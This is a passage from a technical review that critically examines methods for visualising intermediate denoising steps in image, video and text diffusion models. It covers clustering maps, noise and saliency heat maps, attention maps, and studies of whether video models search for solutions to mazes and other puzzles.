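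These maps show where the prompt matters, but an outline in an early map may not belong to the picture being generated. At the first step, the prompt is almost the only information the network has about the picture, so its prompted prediction should be close to an average over all pictures that match the prompt. The tower in the first map could come from that average. If so, it would appear in the same place whatever the starting noise. Lemke and KC ran each prompt with 20 different starting noises, but they don't report comparing the first maps across those runs, which would show whether the tower moves. Their maps also leave out color, because they merge the latent's four channels into a single number at each position.

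### Many runs on one map

All these displays show one run at a time. *EvolvED* (Prasad, van Gorp and colleagues, 2024) places intermediate images from a thousand or more runs on a single two-dimensional map.

They begin with a question, such as which attributes of natural objects arise when, and write prompts to suit it. They save images at 11 evenly spaced points in each run and pass them through a separate network that turns each image into a list of features. They tried two such networks: an ImageNet classifier designed to be robust, and CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text. Finally, they give each image a position on the page by minimizing

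C = α·C_s + β·C_d + γ·C_a

The semantic term C_s comes from t-SNE, a standard method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It puts images with similar features near each other within each sampled step. The displacement term C_d keeps all the images from one step on their own vertical line or ring. The alignment term C_a keeps successive images from the same run at a similar height or angle. In the ring layout, the noisiest images are at the center and the finished ones at the rim, so each run traces a path outward.

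Their first map used GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, with 1,000 images from ten prompts such as "tiger" and "plane". With the robust classifier, sharks and fruit separated within the first 10% of the run because of their broad colors, blue and red. Dogs and tigers on green backgrounds shared a cluster early and separated later. About 60% of the way through, airborne planes were near the birds and grounded planes were near the cars, and they became distinct only toward the end. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model seems to resolve context first and finer details afterward.

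The branching could equally come from the classifier. A large patch of sky stays recognizable under heavier noise than a small plane does, so a classifier applied to a noisy intermediate may detect the sky before it can detect the plane. Prasad and colleagues' comparison of the two networks supports this. Given the same noisy images, CLIP grouped dogs and cars together early on and produced useful groups only in the last 30 to 40% of the run. On clean-image estimates, the two networks worked about equally well. Since the runs were the same, these differences in timing come from the type of image used and the feature network, not from the generator.

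Prasad and colleagues applied CLIP to Stable Diffusion's clean-image estimates. They used one set of 48 prompts describing faces, with 50 images per prompt, and another set describing cats in various styles.

| Feature | When it separates on the map |
| --- | --- |
| Cubist style in cat paintings | About 20% of the way through |
| Wild versus domestic cats | About 30% |
| Gender in faces | Third of the 11 sampled steps |
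| Age in faces | Fourth of the 11 sampled steps |
| Hair color in young people | About halfway |

Some features never separated cleanly. Prompts for an old person with brown or blond hair often produced gray hair. The prompt "a cat" followed almost the same path as "a realistic photo of a domestic cat", which suggests that the model generates a domestic cat by default. Such a map is useful because it reveals patterns that are hard to spot in a few hand-picked runs.

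The timings depend on the settings as well as the model. The hair-color clusters formed gradually with a DDPM sampler, but with Euler Ancestral they stayed mixed for the first 40% of the steps and then separated quickly. Lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 3 slowed clustering for domestic cats, but had less effect on wild cats and cubist paintings. A statement such as "age appears at step 12" should therefore specify the sampler and guidance scale.

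Because the alignment term ties each image to the next one in its run, it can also pull a run that ends among the sharks toward the sharks' side of the map from the start, even while the images are mostly noise. Prasad and colleagues also drew a separate t-SNE map for each step, without alignment, which provides a partial check on this effect. The overall clusters looked similar, and sharks and fruit emerged just as early.

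Prasad and colleagues evaluate their map with two scores. Trustworthiness measures whether each image's seven nearest neighbors on the map are also its neighbors in the extracted features, and continuity measures the reverse. The scores were mostly comparable to those of ordinary t-SNE. Continuity was somewhat worse than in the separate maps, mainly at the noisy early steps, which means the map separated some images with similar features. Viewers most need help with the noisiest steps, though Prasad and colleagues regard them as less relevant because they have little structure. Good scores don't establish that the extracted features correspond to anything the generator uses. The paper includes three case studies but no test with users.

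### Predicted-noise maps of a breast scan

In *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, Dey and Saikia (2026) trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images, with a segmentation map of the anatomy as an extra input. At several points as the model turned noise into a 256-pixel scan, they mapped the strength of the predicted noise at each position instead of displaying the picture. The predicted noise was strong at first and later weakened along tissue boundaries and in glandular regions. They report that anatomical outlines emerged gradually, and they interpret the maps as the model focusing on anatomically relevant areas.

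Dey and Saikia observed this gradual emergence but didn't test it. They report no measure of anatomy at the intermediate steps, no comparison between runs, and no judgments from radiologists or other clinicians. Their measurements, including a Dice score of 0.95 out of 1, are of finished images. That score indicates that the finished scans preserved the anatomy well, but it doesn't show how the anatomy emerged.

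The outline is weak evidence in any case, because the run started from noise joined to a mask of the breast region. The network therefore had the outline before the first step, and any outline in the maps may simply come from that mask.

The weakening along tissue boundaries also has a more ordinary explanation. A network trained on squared error makes a smaller guess wherever it can't tell noise from picture. Suppose the real images vary by λ at some position, and that this variation follows a bell curve. The ideal noise prediction then has variance

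(1−ᾱ) / (ᾱ·λ + 1−ᾱ)

while the true noise has variance 1. Near the end of a run, at ᾱ = 0.99, this comes to 0.99 in a smooth region with λ = 0.0001 and to 0.09 in a detailed region with λ = 0.1. So the predicted noise should fade late in the run, and fade most where there is detail, in any good denoiser. The same thing would happen with pictures of brick walls. Dey and Saikia's maps may well be accurate, but they don't show that the network gives anatomy any special treatment.

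### Chosen examples and different eyes

Anyone who prints intermediate images has to choose which runs to print, and a pattern in a few runs can be an accident. In several runs for "pyramids in Kansas", Lemke and KC saw the prompt's effect on the prediction rise to a peak midway when the picture followed the prompt well, but rise and then stay level when it followed the prompt badly. This pattern mostly disappeared when they generated 130 images from several prompts and sorted them by how well they matched. The averages of 58 good and 36 bad runs showed a different pattern, but single runs varied so much that it was little use for judging any one of them.

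To get a clear view of early latents, Lemke and KC took each one from a 33-step run and finished denoising it in five large steps without the prompt. For "Rhino in a street", they saw an animal form at the fourth latent and a rhino by the ninth. When they kept the prompt on for the extra steps, a rhino appeared from the first latent, because those steps could add one. Removing the prompt was therefore essential, and few displays of intermediate images have a comparable control.

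Over ten runs with different prompts, Lemke and KC judged that a main object first appeared after 12.3 steps on average, or 37% of the way through. They acknowledge that this is subjective. They put the corresponding point in ordinary decoded images at 40 to 50%, so the method shows the object only a few steps earlier on average. Elsewhere in the project, though, they describe only the first 20 or so of 100 steps as noise, and could make out the Kansas pyramids at about step 25. Differences in prompts and run lengths may explain this earlier appearance, but their standard for "visible" may also have changed.

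The people inspecting the images also knew the prompts. Someone who has just typed "rhino" will probably find one in a gray smudge sooner than someone who hasn't. A fairer test would hide the prompts, mix images from different runs, and ask viewers to pick the right description from several. Including some frames of pure noise would show how often viewers claim to see something that isn't there. The feature networks in *EvolvED* avoid part of this problem because they process every image the same way and don't receive the prompt, but they fail to detect some features.

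### Which generators researchers have inspected

Most of what researchers have learned about diffusion models comes from a few kinds of generator. Of the 81 papers in the review by Lakhani and colleagues, whose searches ended in March 2025, 35 examined Stable Diffusion in its U-Net form, 9 examined other latent U-Nets, 34 examined U-Nets of the DDPM family, and only 4 examined diffusion transformers. Some papers covered several models, so the counts overlap. They include every type of interpretability study in the review, not just the 14 on denoising dynamics. Timings from U-Nets might hold for newer transformer models that predict velocity, but researchers would have to check, and a display that works for one type may not work for the other.

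Distilled generators have far fewer intermediate images to inspect. Distillation trains a network to produce in a few steps the kind of result that took an earlier model dozens. Lakhani and colleagues mention latent consistency models, which learn to go from noise to picture in one step. A one-step run has no intermediates between the starting noise and the finished latent, and its only clean-image estimate is the final picture. A four-step run has three noisy intermediates and four estimates, the last of which is the final picture.

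A consistency model's early estimates also differ from those of an ordinary network, whose first estimate is a blurred average. A consistency model learns to predict the single image at the end of the deterministic path from its current x_t, so if it did this perfectly, even its first estimate would be sharp and complete. A finished-looking horse in the first frame therefore doesn't show whether the pose came before the coat, because the network computed both in the same pass.

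Some distilled models also build guidance into the network, which removes the separate unprompted prediction that Lemke and KC needed for their maps. An observer could run the original many-step model from the same starting noise, but a different network would be producing those intermediate images. In a one-step generator, the only intermediate quantities to examine are the network's activations.

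## Whether the visible steps show a model working out an answer

In 2026, several groups gave diffusion models mazes and other puzzles and decoded the intermediate steps. A maze has right and wrong answers, so an observer can judge the intermediate images in a way that isn't possible with a picture of a horse, which has no correct pose. The groups disagree about whether the steps show a model working toward a solution.

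Most of these studies use video models, which run the same denoising process as an image generator. Their latent holds a whole clip instead of one picture, and each step updates all the frames together. The user supplies a prompt and a picture of the puzzle as the first frame, and the answer is the movement in the finished clip. If a robot has to cross a maze, its route can show up in an early clean-image estimate as a faint robot moving through the corridors. One group later applied the same analysis to an image model.

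### Several answers in one estimate

In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of the open video generator Wan2.2 trained further on about a million puzzle videos. They found decoded noisy latents uninformative, so at each step they used the predicted velocity to estimate the clean image and decoded that estimate.

Many of the early estimates contained more than one answer. In what the researchers call multi-path exploration, the alternatives are in different places. For example, a robot takes both the upper and lower routes through a maze before the upper one fades, and a plant that belongs on a shelf moves toward four different levels before settling on one. In superposition-based exploration, the alternatives lie on top of each other. Large and small circles overlap where the next item in a size pattern should go, and a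 rotating L-shape appears as a blur of many angles.

Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and saw one of these patterns in 72% of them. The others were mostly simpler tasks that went straight to a solution. They call the process "Chain-of-Steps" and compare it to breadth-first search, an algorithm that follows many branches of a problem in parallel. They also give examples of self-correction, such as a group of rotated cubes that starts with the wrong number of cubes and ends with the right one, but they don't report how often it happens.

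Wang and colleagues also replaced the latents of all the frames with fresh noise at a single step. The model's score on a puzzle benchmark, where people score 0.974 out of 1, fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing a single frame with noise at every step lowered the score much less. They conclude that reasoning happens along the denoising steps and not from frame to frame.

The milder result shows that the other frames hold enough information to repair a damaged one. But the large drop is weak evidence of reasoning. Only the noisy latent carries the developing clip from one step to the next, so wiping it out partway would also ruin a clip that requires no reasoning, such as one of waves on a beach.

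In another experiment, Wang and colleagues ran the network on two arrangements of objects and, at the first step, replaced one layer's activations in the first run with those from the second. Swapping a single layer, roughly between layers 15 and 35 of 40, was enough to change which object the model picked out. The result held for ten pairs of objects, such as cat and bicycle, with five starting noises each. This is good evidence about where the network represents the target object, but it doesn't show that the model searches through possible solutions, because picking out an object doesn't require a search.

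Finally, they averaged the activations of layers 20 to 29 at the first step across three runs with different starting noise. The score rose from 0.685 to 0.716. With four runs it reached 0.729, but with six it fell to 0.675, below the original score. The gains suggest that different runs share some bias toward the right answer from the first step, as the researchers had hypothesized.

In *VBVR-Pro*, a follow-up with many of the same researchers, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patterns in another version of Wan2.2 and in SenseNova-U1, which answers with a mixture of text and images. Both models were trained on a larger set of puzzles. Both showed several candidate paths at early steps and then converged on the shortest feasible one. Wan2.2, the video model, showed the candidates as moving objects, while SenseNova-U1 drew them as lines on the picture. Both models also showed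 overlapping states. So the patterns aren't unique to video, although Xu and colleagues illustrate them with selected examples and don't measure how common they are.

Removing the intermediate images that SenseNova-U1 produces on the way to its answer cut its score from 0.638 to 0.099, while removing the intermediate text cut it only to 0.533. The experiment shows that the model relies on a sequence of completed images, each made in its own denoising run. It does not test whether the model also relies on the faint alternatives within a single run.

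Video models may also have more room for such alternatives than image models. When Wang and colleagues adapted VBVR-Wan2.2 to output a single picture by dropping the intermediate frames after a few steps, its score fell to 0.581. A version distilled from 50 steps to four scored 0.605. In some tasks, its first step removed so much noise that the candidates became hard to see.

### How often the visible answer improves

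In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the claim of self-correction quantitatively. Their benchmark has 27 kinds of task in realistic scenes, such as driving a toy car through a maze or packing a bag. They ran 117 task instances on four open models (Wan2.2, VBVR-Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and LTX2.3) with 40 denoising steps. They decoded each run at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40 and compared each decoded video with the next, which gave 702 pairs.

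Each pair of videos received one label. A pair was "unrecognizable" if at least one video was too unclear to show an answer, and "stable" if both showed the same answer. Pairs with different answers were labeled by whether the answer went from correct to wrong, from wrong to correct, or from one wrong answer to another. Only a change from wrong to correct counts as self-correction.

| Steps compared | Unrecognizable | Stable | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
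| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 69.2% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 9.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 41.9% | 49.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.2% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| 4 and 10 | 6.8% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| 10 and 20 | 0.0% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| 20 and 40 | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

Each row covers 117 pairs, so 0.9% is one pair. Across the whole study, the visible answer changed from wrong to correct twice, from correct to wrong five times, and from one wrong answer to another 95 times. He and colleagues conclude that later steps mostly refine an early guess, even when that guess already breaks the rules.

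Revision gets rarer throughout the run. Among pairs where both videos were readable, the answer changed in 42% between steps 1 and 2. The rate was about 4% per step between steps 4 and 10, and about 0.5% per step between steps 20 and 40. The 23% and 25% between steps 4 and 20 don't indicate a peak, because those two rows cover 6 and 10 steps, while the first three cover one step each.

He and colleagues say only that they used decoded intermediates. These were probably clean-image estimates, because nearly a third of the pairs from steps 1 and 2 were readable, and the noisy latent is almost pure noise at that point.

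He and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of self-correction may also be low because these models solve few of the tasks, so a change will usually replace one wrong answer with another. The table also pools all four models, so it can't show whether VBVR-Wan2.2, the one trained on puzzles, corrected itself more often than the others.

More fundamentally, the labels allow each video only one answer. An estimate with two faint routes might well count as unrecognizable, and if the correct route then became the final answer, the change wouldn't appear in the table as a correction. So the study is good evidence that models rarely correct an answer once it is readable, but it doesn't rule out that they search among faint alternatives before then.

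Any such search would have to be quick. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) tested Wan2.2 on mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping into a frozen lake. They measured the movement in each square of the maze for each clean-image estimate, and compared the pattern with that of the finished clip. Across 163 mazes of 4 × 4 squares, the average similarity was already 93% at step 5 of 40 and nearly perfect by step 10.

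The early estimate also predicts whether the run will succeed. Newman and colleagues wrote a program that scores the route at step 5, rewarding progress toward the gift and penalizing time in the lake. On the small mazes, the program's top two runs succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for runs picked at random.

The researchers then tested how firmly a run is committed to its route. They took the estimate partway through, added noise back, and finished the run again. The new route differed from the original by at most 25% on their measure, whereas routes from different starting noises differed by 68%. The route stayed largely the same even when they added the noise back after the first step. This fits theories of early commitment, in which the model can settle a choice while the image is still a tiny share of the noisy latent.

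Some of the failures are hard to explain if the model searches for routes and checks them against the rules. In "decoy" mazes, the gift is one square from the elf but a lake tile blocks the direct path, and the legal detour takes only four or five moves. Only 6% of runs solved these mazes, and the most common failure was to walk straight through the lake. By contrast, 69% of runs solved mazes that were more than 75% lake, with a single narrow corridor of three to seven moves. Newman and colleagues used only four mazes of each kind, so the percentages are rough, but the large gap suggests that the model favors routes that look direct, whether or not they are legal.

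### Search or averaging

An average over the outcomes that are still possible would also show overlaid routes. The ideal clean-image estimate is such an average, so if two routes are still possible, both should appear at partial strength.

They should also separate over the run without any search. Suppose only two clips, A and B, are possible, and they are equally likely at the start. Let D be the distance between their latents. In a rectified-flow model, at a noise level t in a run that will end in A, the log-odds in favor of A average

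(1−t)² · D² / (2t²)

If D is 10, log-odds of this size give A a weight of about 53% at t = 0.95, 65% at t = 0.9 and 96% at t = 0.8. A viewer would see two figures of nearly equal strength, and then one would fade. The model ends up with A because the noise happened to favor it. The formula doesn't compare the merits of the routes, even though the images would make it look as if the model had considered both and rejected one.

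Wang and colleagues anticipate an objection of this kind and give two replies. First, they argue that ordinary blur and ghosting lack clear meaning, while the candidates they saw are coherent and fit the task. However, an average of coherent answers would also contain coherent candidates. Second, they argue that the candidates are much more pronounced in the puzzle-trained model than in general video generators. Averaging can explain this too, because a model that has learned the puzzles should give most of its weight to a few sensible moves, which are easier to see than a wide spread of vague ones.

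Even to produce an average that shows faint robots only on legal routes, the network has to find those routes in the picture, possibly within a single pass. The disagreement is about whether later steps improve on what the first ones found. Wang and colleagues themselves say that reasoning means selecting and refining a solution from among several outcomes, and that it isn't enough for them to coexist.

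An experiment could test for selection using a maze with one legal route and one tempting route that crosses a wall. The experimenter would stop the run when both routes are visible, measure how strongly each one shows in the estimate, and then finish the run several hundred times from that same noisy latent, using a sampler that adds fresh noise. For an ideal denoiser, the average of all the later estimates equals the current one, so a legal route that shows at 30% strength should appear in about 30% of the final images. If it appears in 60% of them, the later steps are adding something that the earlier ones lacked, as a search would.

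The experimenter would have to turn off classifier-free guidance, which distorts the relative strengths of the routes. A maze with two equally good routes would be a control. If the fainter route gets stronger there too, the likely cause is a poorly calibrated network. The re-noising test by Newman and colleagues is similar to this experiment, but it measured how much the routes differed, not which kind of route appeared in the final image.

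For now, averaging explains the pictures with fewer assumptions. The counts from He and colleagues also tend to support it. Once answers were readable, two were corrected and five got worse, so there is no sign that right answers become more common after that point. The question is still open for the first few steps, because the candidates overlap then and the labels are least informative.

Reinforcement learning could change this. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of Wan2.2 with rewards for correct finished clips, and its benchmark score rose from 0.470 to 0.548. In one puzzle they show, the model has to complete a sequence of colors. Before this training, its estimate turned blue, a wrong answer, within the first few of 30 steps and stayed blue. Afterward, its estimate began as purple, also wrong, but had shifted toward the correct pink by the seventh step. One chosen example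 can't show that the model regularly corrects itself. But a model trained on rewards is no longer simply minimizing squared error, so its estimates need not be averages. It would therefore be a good candidate for the experiment above.

Some designers already assume that a model searches among possible answers as it denoises. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model that deliberately leaves its coarse plans noisy so that several remain possible.

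Text diffusion models are easier to read than image models because an undecided word can appear as a list of likely words instead of a blur. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens over about 12 steps on average (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), an audit of the model, found that the model's intermediate states are mostly guesses at the final tokens in the same or neighboring positions. The audit could classify more than 85% of the top candidate tokens even at the first steps, and it concludes that these states are largely interpretable.

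## Heat maps of what the network responds to at each step

A saliency map shows which parts of a noisy latent affect the network's output. An experimenter can draw one at any step, even when the latent looks like static. Park and colleagues built two tools for drawing these maps, to find out which regions the model recovers at each step and which concepts from the prompt it prioritizes. They also varied the spacing of the steps, but they made the heat maps from ordinary runs.

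### Hiding random parts of the latent

The tool DF-RISE adapts a method for image classifiers. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) covered parts of a photograph with many random masks and recorded the probability that a classifier gave to a class such as "horse" for each one. They then added the masks together, weighting each by the probability it produced. Pixels that tended to be visible when the probability was high came out bright.

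A denoising network outputs a grid of predicted noise, not a probability, so Park and colleagues use a similarity score instead. For the latent R at a given step, DF-RISE works like this:

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve for each position in the latent. Set the mask M to 1 where the number is above a threshold and to 0 elsewhere.
2. Multiply the latent by the mask and run the U-Net, f, on the result.
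3. Score how similar this output is to the output for the unmasked latent.
4. Multiply the mask by the score and add it to a running total.
5. Repeat N times, then rescale the total to run from 0 to 1.

Before rescaling, the map is

S = Σ_n s(f(R ⊙ M_n), f(R)) · M_n

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position, and the score is

s(a, b) = (σ_ab + C) / (σ_a · σ_b + C)

Here σ_ab is the covariance of the two outputs, σ_a and σ_b are their standard deviations, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This score is one of the three parts of SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Park and colleagues drop the other two, brightness and contrast, because they consider them unsuitable for comparing noise. Their printed equation for S omits the final M_n, but their algorithm includes it. Without M_n, the sum would be a single number rather than a map.

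This example uses a latent with four positions, A to D, and masks that each keep two of them. The scores are made up.

| Positions kept | Similarity to the unmasked output |
| --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| A and D | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.4 |
| B and D | 0.3 |
| C and D | 0.2 |

Position A totals 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, B totals 1.6, C 1.4 and D 1.2. Rescaling these totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 gives 1, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. D's zero means only that it scored lowest, not that the network ignored it.

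Rescaling causes more trouble in a real latent, which has 4,096 positions. Suppose DF-RISE draws 1,000 masks that each keep about half the positions. By chance, some positions will be kept about 445 times and others about 555 times. If the network produced the same similarity score for every mask, the map should be blank, but rescaling would stretch these chance differences over the whole color range. Park and colleagues don't report how many masks they drew. The original RISE enlarges a coarse random grid into blocks instead of disturbing single pixels (*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, 2021), so it has far fewer independent positions to compare.

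DF-RISE has a further problem at the early steps, when the latent is almost pure noise. A network can then predict the noise well just by returning its input, as *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the U-Net did exactly that, the similarity score would equal the square root of the share of the latent's summed squared values that the mask kept. The map would be bright wherever the noise happened to be strong, and would have nothing to do with a horse. A real U-Net does more than copy its input, but DF-RISE doesn't separate the effect of copying from the rest. Running DF-RISE on a function that returns its input would show how much of an early map comes from the noise alone.

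Masked latents also differ from the latents the network was trained on, which contained noise at every position. The network's response to a latent full of zeros may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in a normal run. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* addresses the same problem in classifiers by giving less weight to masked images that look abnormal.

### Following gradients back from a sum

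Park and colleagues' other tool, DF-CAM, uses the activations inside the network. It adapts Grad-CAM, another method for classifiers. A layer of a U-Net holds a stack of feature maps, which are grids of activations that respond to different patterns. Grad-CAM calculates how much a chosen output would change if the values in each feature map rose slightly, then adds up the feature maps, weighting each by that amount.

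In a classifier, the chosen output is the score for one class. *ASCG* (2026) keeps this arrangement in a diffusion model by adding a separate classifier that reads noisy latents, so each of its maps belongs to a named concept. DF-CAM has no classifier and uses the sum of all the numbers in the U-Net's output:

α_k = (1/λ) · Σ_ij ∂(Σ output) / ∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A^k)

A^k is the k-th feature map, λ is the number of positions in it, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

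The sum is a strange target for a heat map. A feature that raises the predicted noise on one side of the horse's outline and lowers it equally on the other would help to draw an edge, but it wouldn't change the sum, so its weight would be zero. The map also depends on an arbitrary sign. A network trained to output the noise multiplied by −1, with a sampler adjusted to match, would produce the same pictures, but every α_k would change sign, and the map would highlight the regions that ReLU had hidden.

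*Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) also applies Grad-CAM to a network's summed output, in this case the grid of numbers from a U-Net that predicts a physical field. The maps from the U-Net's first stage roughly agree with those from methods that hide parts of the input. So the sum can be informative, but that agreement is for one layer in a quite different task, and Park and colleagues don't report which layer they used.

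### The deletion and insertion scores

Park and colleagues describe their maps as faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A reader can't tell whether a map meets this definition just by looking at it.

They therefore used two tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important according to the map, and plots a score as they are removed. The insertion test adds pixels back in the same order. Each test's result is the area under its curve.

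With a classifier, the plotted score is usually the probability of the right class. Removing important pixels should lower it quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better for deletion and a larger one is better for insertion. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) marks its results this way. Park and colleagues instead plotted FID, which measures the distance between the damaged and original images. Removing important pixels should increase this distance quickly and adding them back should reduce it quickly, so a larger area is better for deletion and a smaller one for insertion.

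The arrows in the paper's results table agree with this, but the caption reverses the directions, perhaps because they were carried over from classifier studies. If the caption were right, DF-RISE would be the worst method at deletion and DF-CAM the worst at insertion, which would contradict the rest of the paper.

The prompts came from 1,000 captions in the Karpathy test split, a standard collection, and the 30-step setup was the same as in the astronaut run.

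| Test | Random order | LIME | DF-RISE | DF-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion (higher is better) | 0.6553 | 0.5947 | 0.8042 | 0.7012 |
| Insertion (lower is better) | 0.6411 | 0.6925 | 0.5933 | 0.5532 |

LIME divides an image into segments and estimates the effect of hiding each one. It did worse than a random order on both tests, which Park and colleagues attribute to its dependence on the quality of the segments. Beating LIME therefore means little, and the random order is a more useful comparison. The researchers' own tools both beat the random order, DF-RISE by 0.149 on deletion but only 0.048 on insertion, and DF-CAM by 0.046 on deletion and 0.088 on insertion. Park and colleagues give no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much the smaller differences mean.

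A bigger problem is that the test may not measure what the denoising network responds to. Park and colleagues describe removing pixels from an image and comparing the damaged image with the original, but they don't mention running the denoising network again on a damaged latent. If they only compared pictures, the scores reflect how much the highlighted pixels matter to the image-recognition network that FID relies on. Any map that marked heads and faces would then probably do well, even if it were wrong about what the denoising network used, because deleting a horse's head changes a picture more than deleting some grass does.

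Even when a deletion test reruns the explained network, its result depends on the experimenter's choices. These include the size of the removed patches and the values that replace them, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

Park and colleagues also changed the parts of DF-RISE one at a time.

| Version | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DF-RISE as designed | 0.8042 | 0.5933 |
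| FID as the similarity score | 0.6247 | 0.6250 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.6166 | 0.5850 |
| Contrast from SSIM | 0.6051 | 0.7563 |
| Masks from the original RISE | 0.6553 | 0.6397 |

The high deletion score depends on the exact design, since none of the other versions did better than a random order on that test. With the original RISE masks, the score matches the random order's to four decimal places (0.6553), which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

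The result for cosine similarity is also puzzling. Apart from the constant C, the structural score is the correlation between the two outputs, which equals cosine similarity when both outputs average zero. Predicted noise should average close to zero, so the two versions ought to produce similar maps, but their deletion scores differ by 0.19. Park and colleagues may have calculated the structural score in small windows and averaged the results, as SSIM software usually does, which could explain the difference.

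They also compared the maps by eye for the astronaut on Mars. The cosine version left out Mars, while the structural version highlighted everything in the prompt, and they count this in its favor. But that assumes the network was responding to Mars at that step, which is what the maps are used to determine.

### From the horse's head to the saddle

In the astronaut run, the DF-RISE maps began with the heads and then spread. Park and colleagues describe the same order in other runs, where a bicycle's handlebars, a bear's head and the cubic shape of a piece of sushi appeared early and a skateboard later. They conclude that the model first builds "semantic structure" and then fills in detail, whereas people, in their view, start a drawing from the outlines.

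In the DF-CAM maps, the horse's head and tail were bright in early steps and the saddle was highlighted later. The researchers took the saddle highlighting to show how the model depicts "riding". To support this, they plotted a relevance score between each word and the image at every step. They picked steps 2 and 4 of the astronaut run because the scores for "horse" and "astronaut" changed sharply there, and reported that the highlighted area moved from the astronaut to the horse.

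Neither tool's calculation isolates the effect of any one word. The prompt affects the maps because it affects the network's output, but the formulas don't connect a bright saddle to "riding" in particular. The word "horse" could also explain it, since a saddle is part of a ridden horse's equipment. An experimenter could test this by rerunning the same starting noise with the prompt "an astronaut standing next to a saddled horse". If the saddle were just as bright, "riding" would be a poor explanation.

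The examples are also selected. For DF-RISE, the paper shows 12 prompts and four of the 30 steps for each, chosen to make changes noticeable. Park and colleagues don't count how many runs start with a head, or how often a run starts with something unexpected such as a patch of background, so the 12 examples suggest a pattern but don't establish how common it is.

They also describe the early steps as having a higher signal-to-noise ratio, but the ratio is lowest there. This error doesn't affect the maps, because neither calculation uses the ratio, but it does affect how to interpret them. The latent contains the least information about a head at the early steps, so a bright head in an early map needs stronger supporting evidence than one in a map from near the end.

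Park and colleagues write that the heat maps help users understand the process, but their study had no human participants, so it didn't test whether people who see the maps understand a run better than people who don't.

Cross-attention maps in *D-Fusion* (2025) show a different order. They locate objects imprecisely at early steps and accurately at middle steps, and focus on details such as a cat's face only at late steps. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since DF-RISE measures sensitivity to the latent and cross-attention maps measure attention to a word. But DF-RISE alone isn't enough to conclude that the model draws the head first.

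### Attention maps for each word

Unlike DF-RISE and DF-CAM, cross-attention gives every word its own map. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) showed maps for "bear" and "bird" at several steps of a run. Later that year, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined the maps from an entire run into one. Their method, DAAM, enlarges the attention weights for word k from every layer to the size of the image and adds them up:

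D_k(x, y) = Σ over steps, layers and heads of F_k(x, y)

F_k is the enlarged map from one of a layer's several parallel attention heads. DAAM gets a sharp outline by keeping only the positions where the map's value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum.

Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with their nouns shuffled, and outlined the objects by hand. They scored DAAM's outlines by dividing the area shared with the hand-drawn outlines by the total area covered by either, times 100. On the ordinary captions, DAAM scored 64.8 for common objects, compared with 20.4 for marking the whole image, 35.8 for the better of two unsupervised segmentation methods, and 84.0 for the best system trained for the task. This is a good result, since DAAM was never trained to outline anything.

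Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate maps for other kinds of words. Nouns, verbs and adjectives got ratings close to "good", and adverbs and numerals were closer to "fair". They say they aimed to show that the maps are plausible, and they concede that different maps could explain the same word. This claim is appropriately modest, because even an accurate outline of the horse doesn't show that the network needed the attention weights to put it there.

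The maps did help identify failures. When a prompt named two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, the maps for the two words overlapped about twice as much as they did for dissimilar things, and the model more often left out one of the two things. Both objects appeared in over 70% of the images when the maps overlapped little, but in between 10% and 36% when they overlapped a lot.

Adding up the maps over the whole run hides the order in which they change, so later tools such as *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) display them step by step. Studies differ on when the maps take shape. In 50-step runs, *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* finds that they reach their final shape early. *AttenCraft* (2024) reports blurry maps above t = 600 and clear outlines only below t = 400, which an evenly spaced run reaches 60% of the way through.

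Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure clarity. The first study divides each step's match with the finished image by the match at the last step, so a high value means the map is nearly as good as the last step's map, which may itself be inaccurate. *AttenCraft* needs outlines good enough to cut objects out of training pictures, which is a stricter standard.

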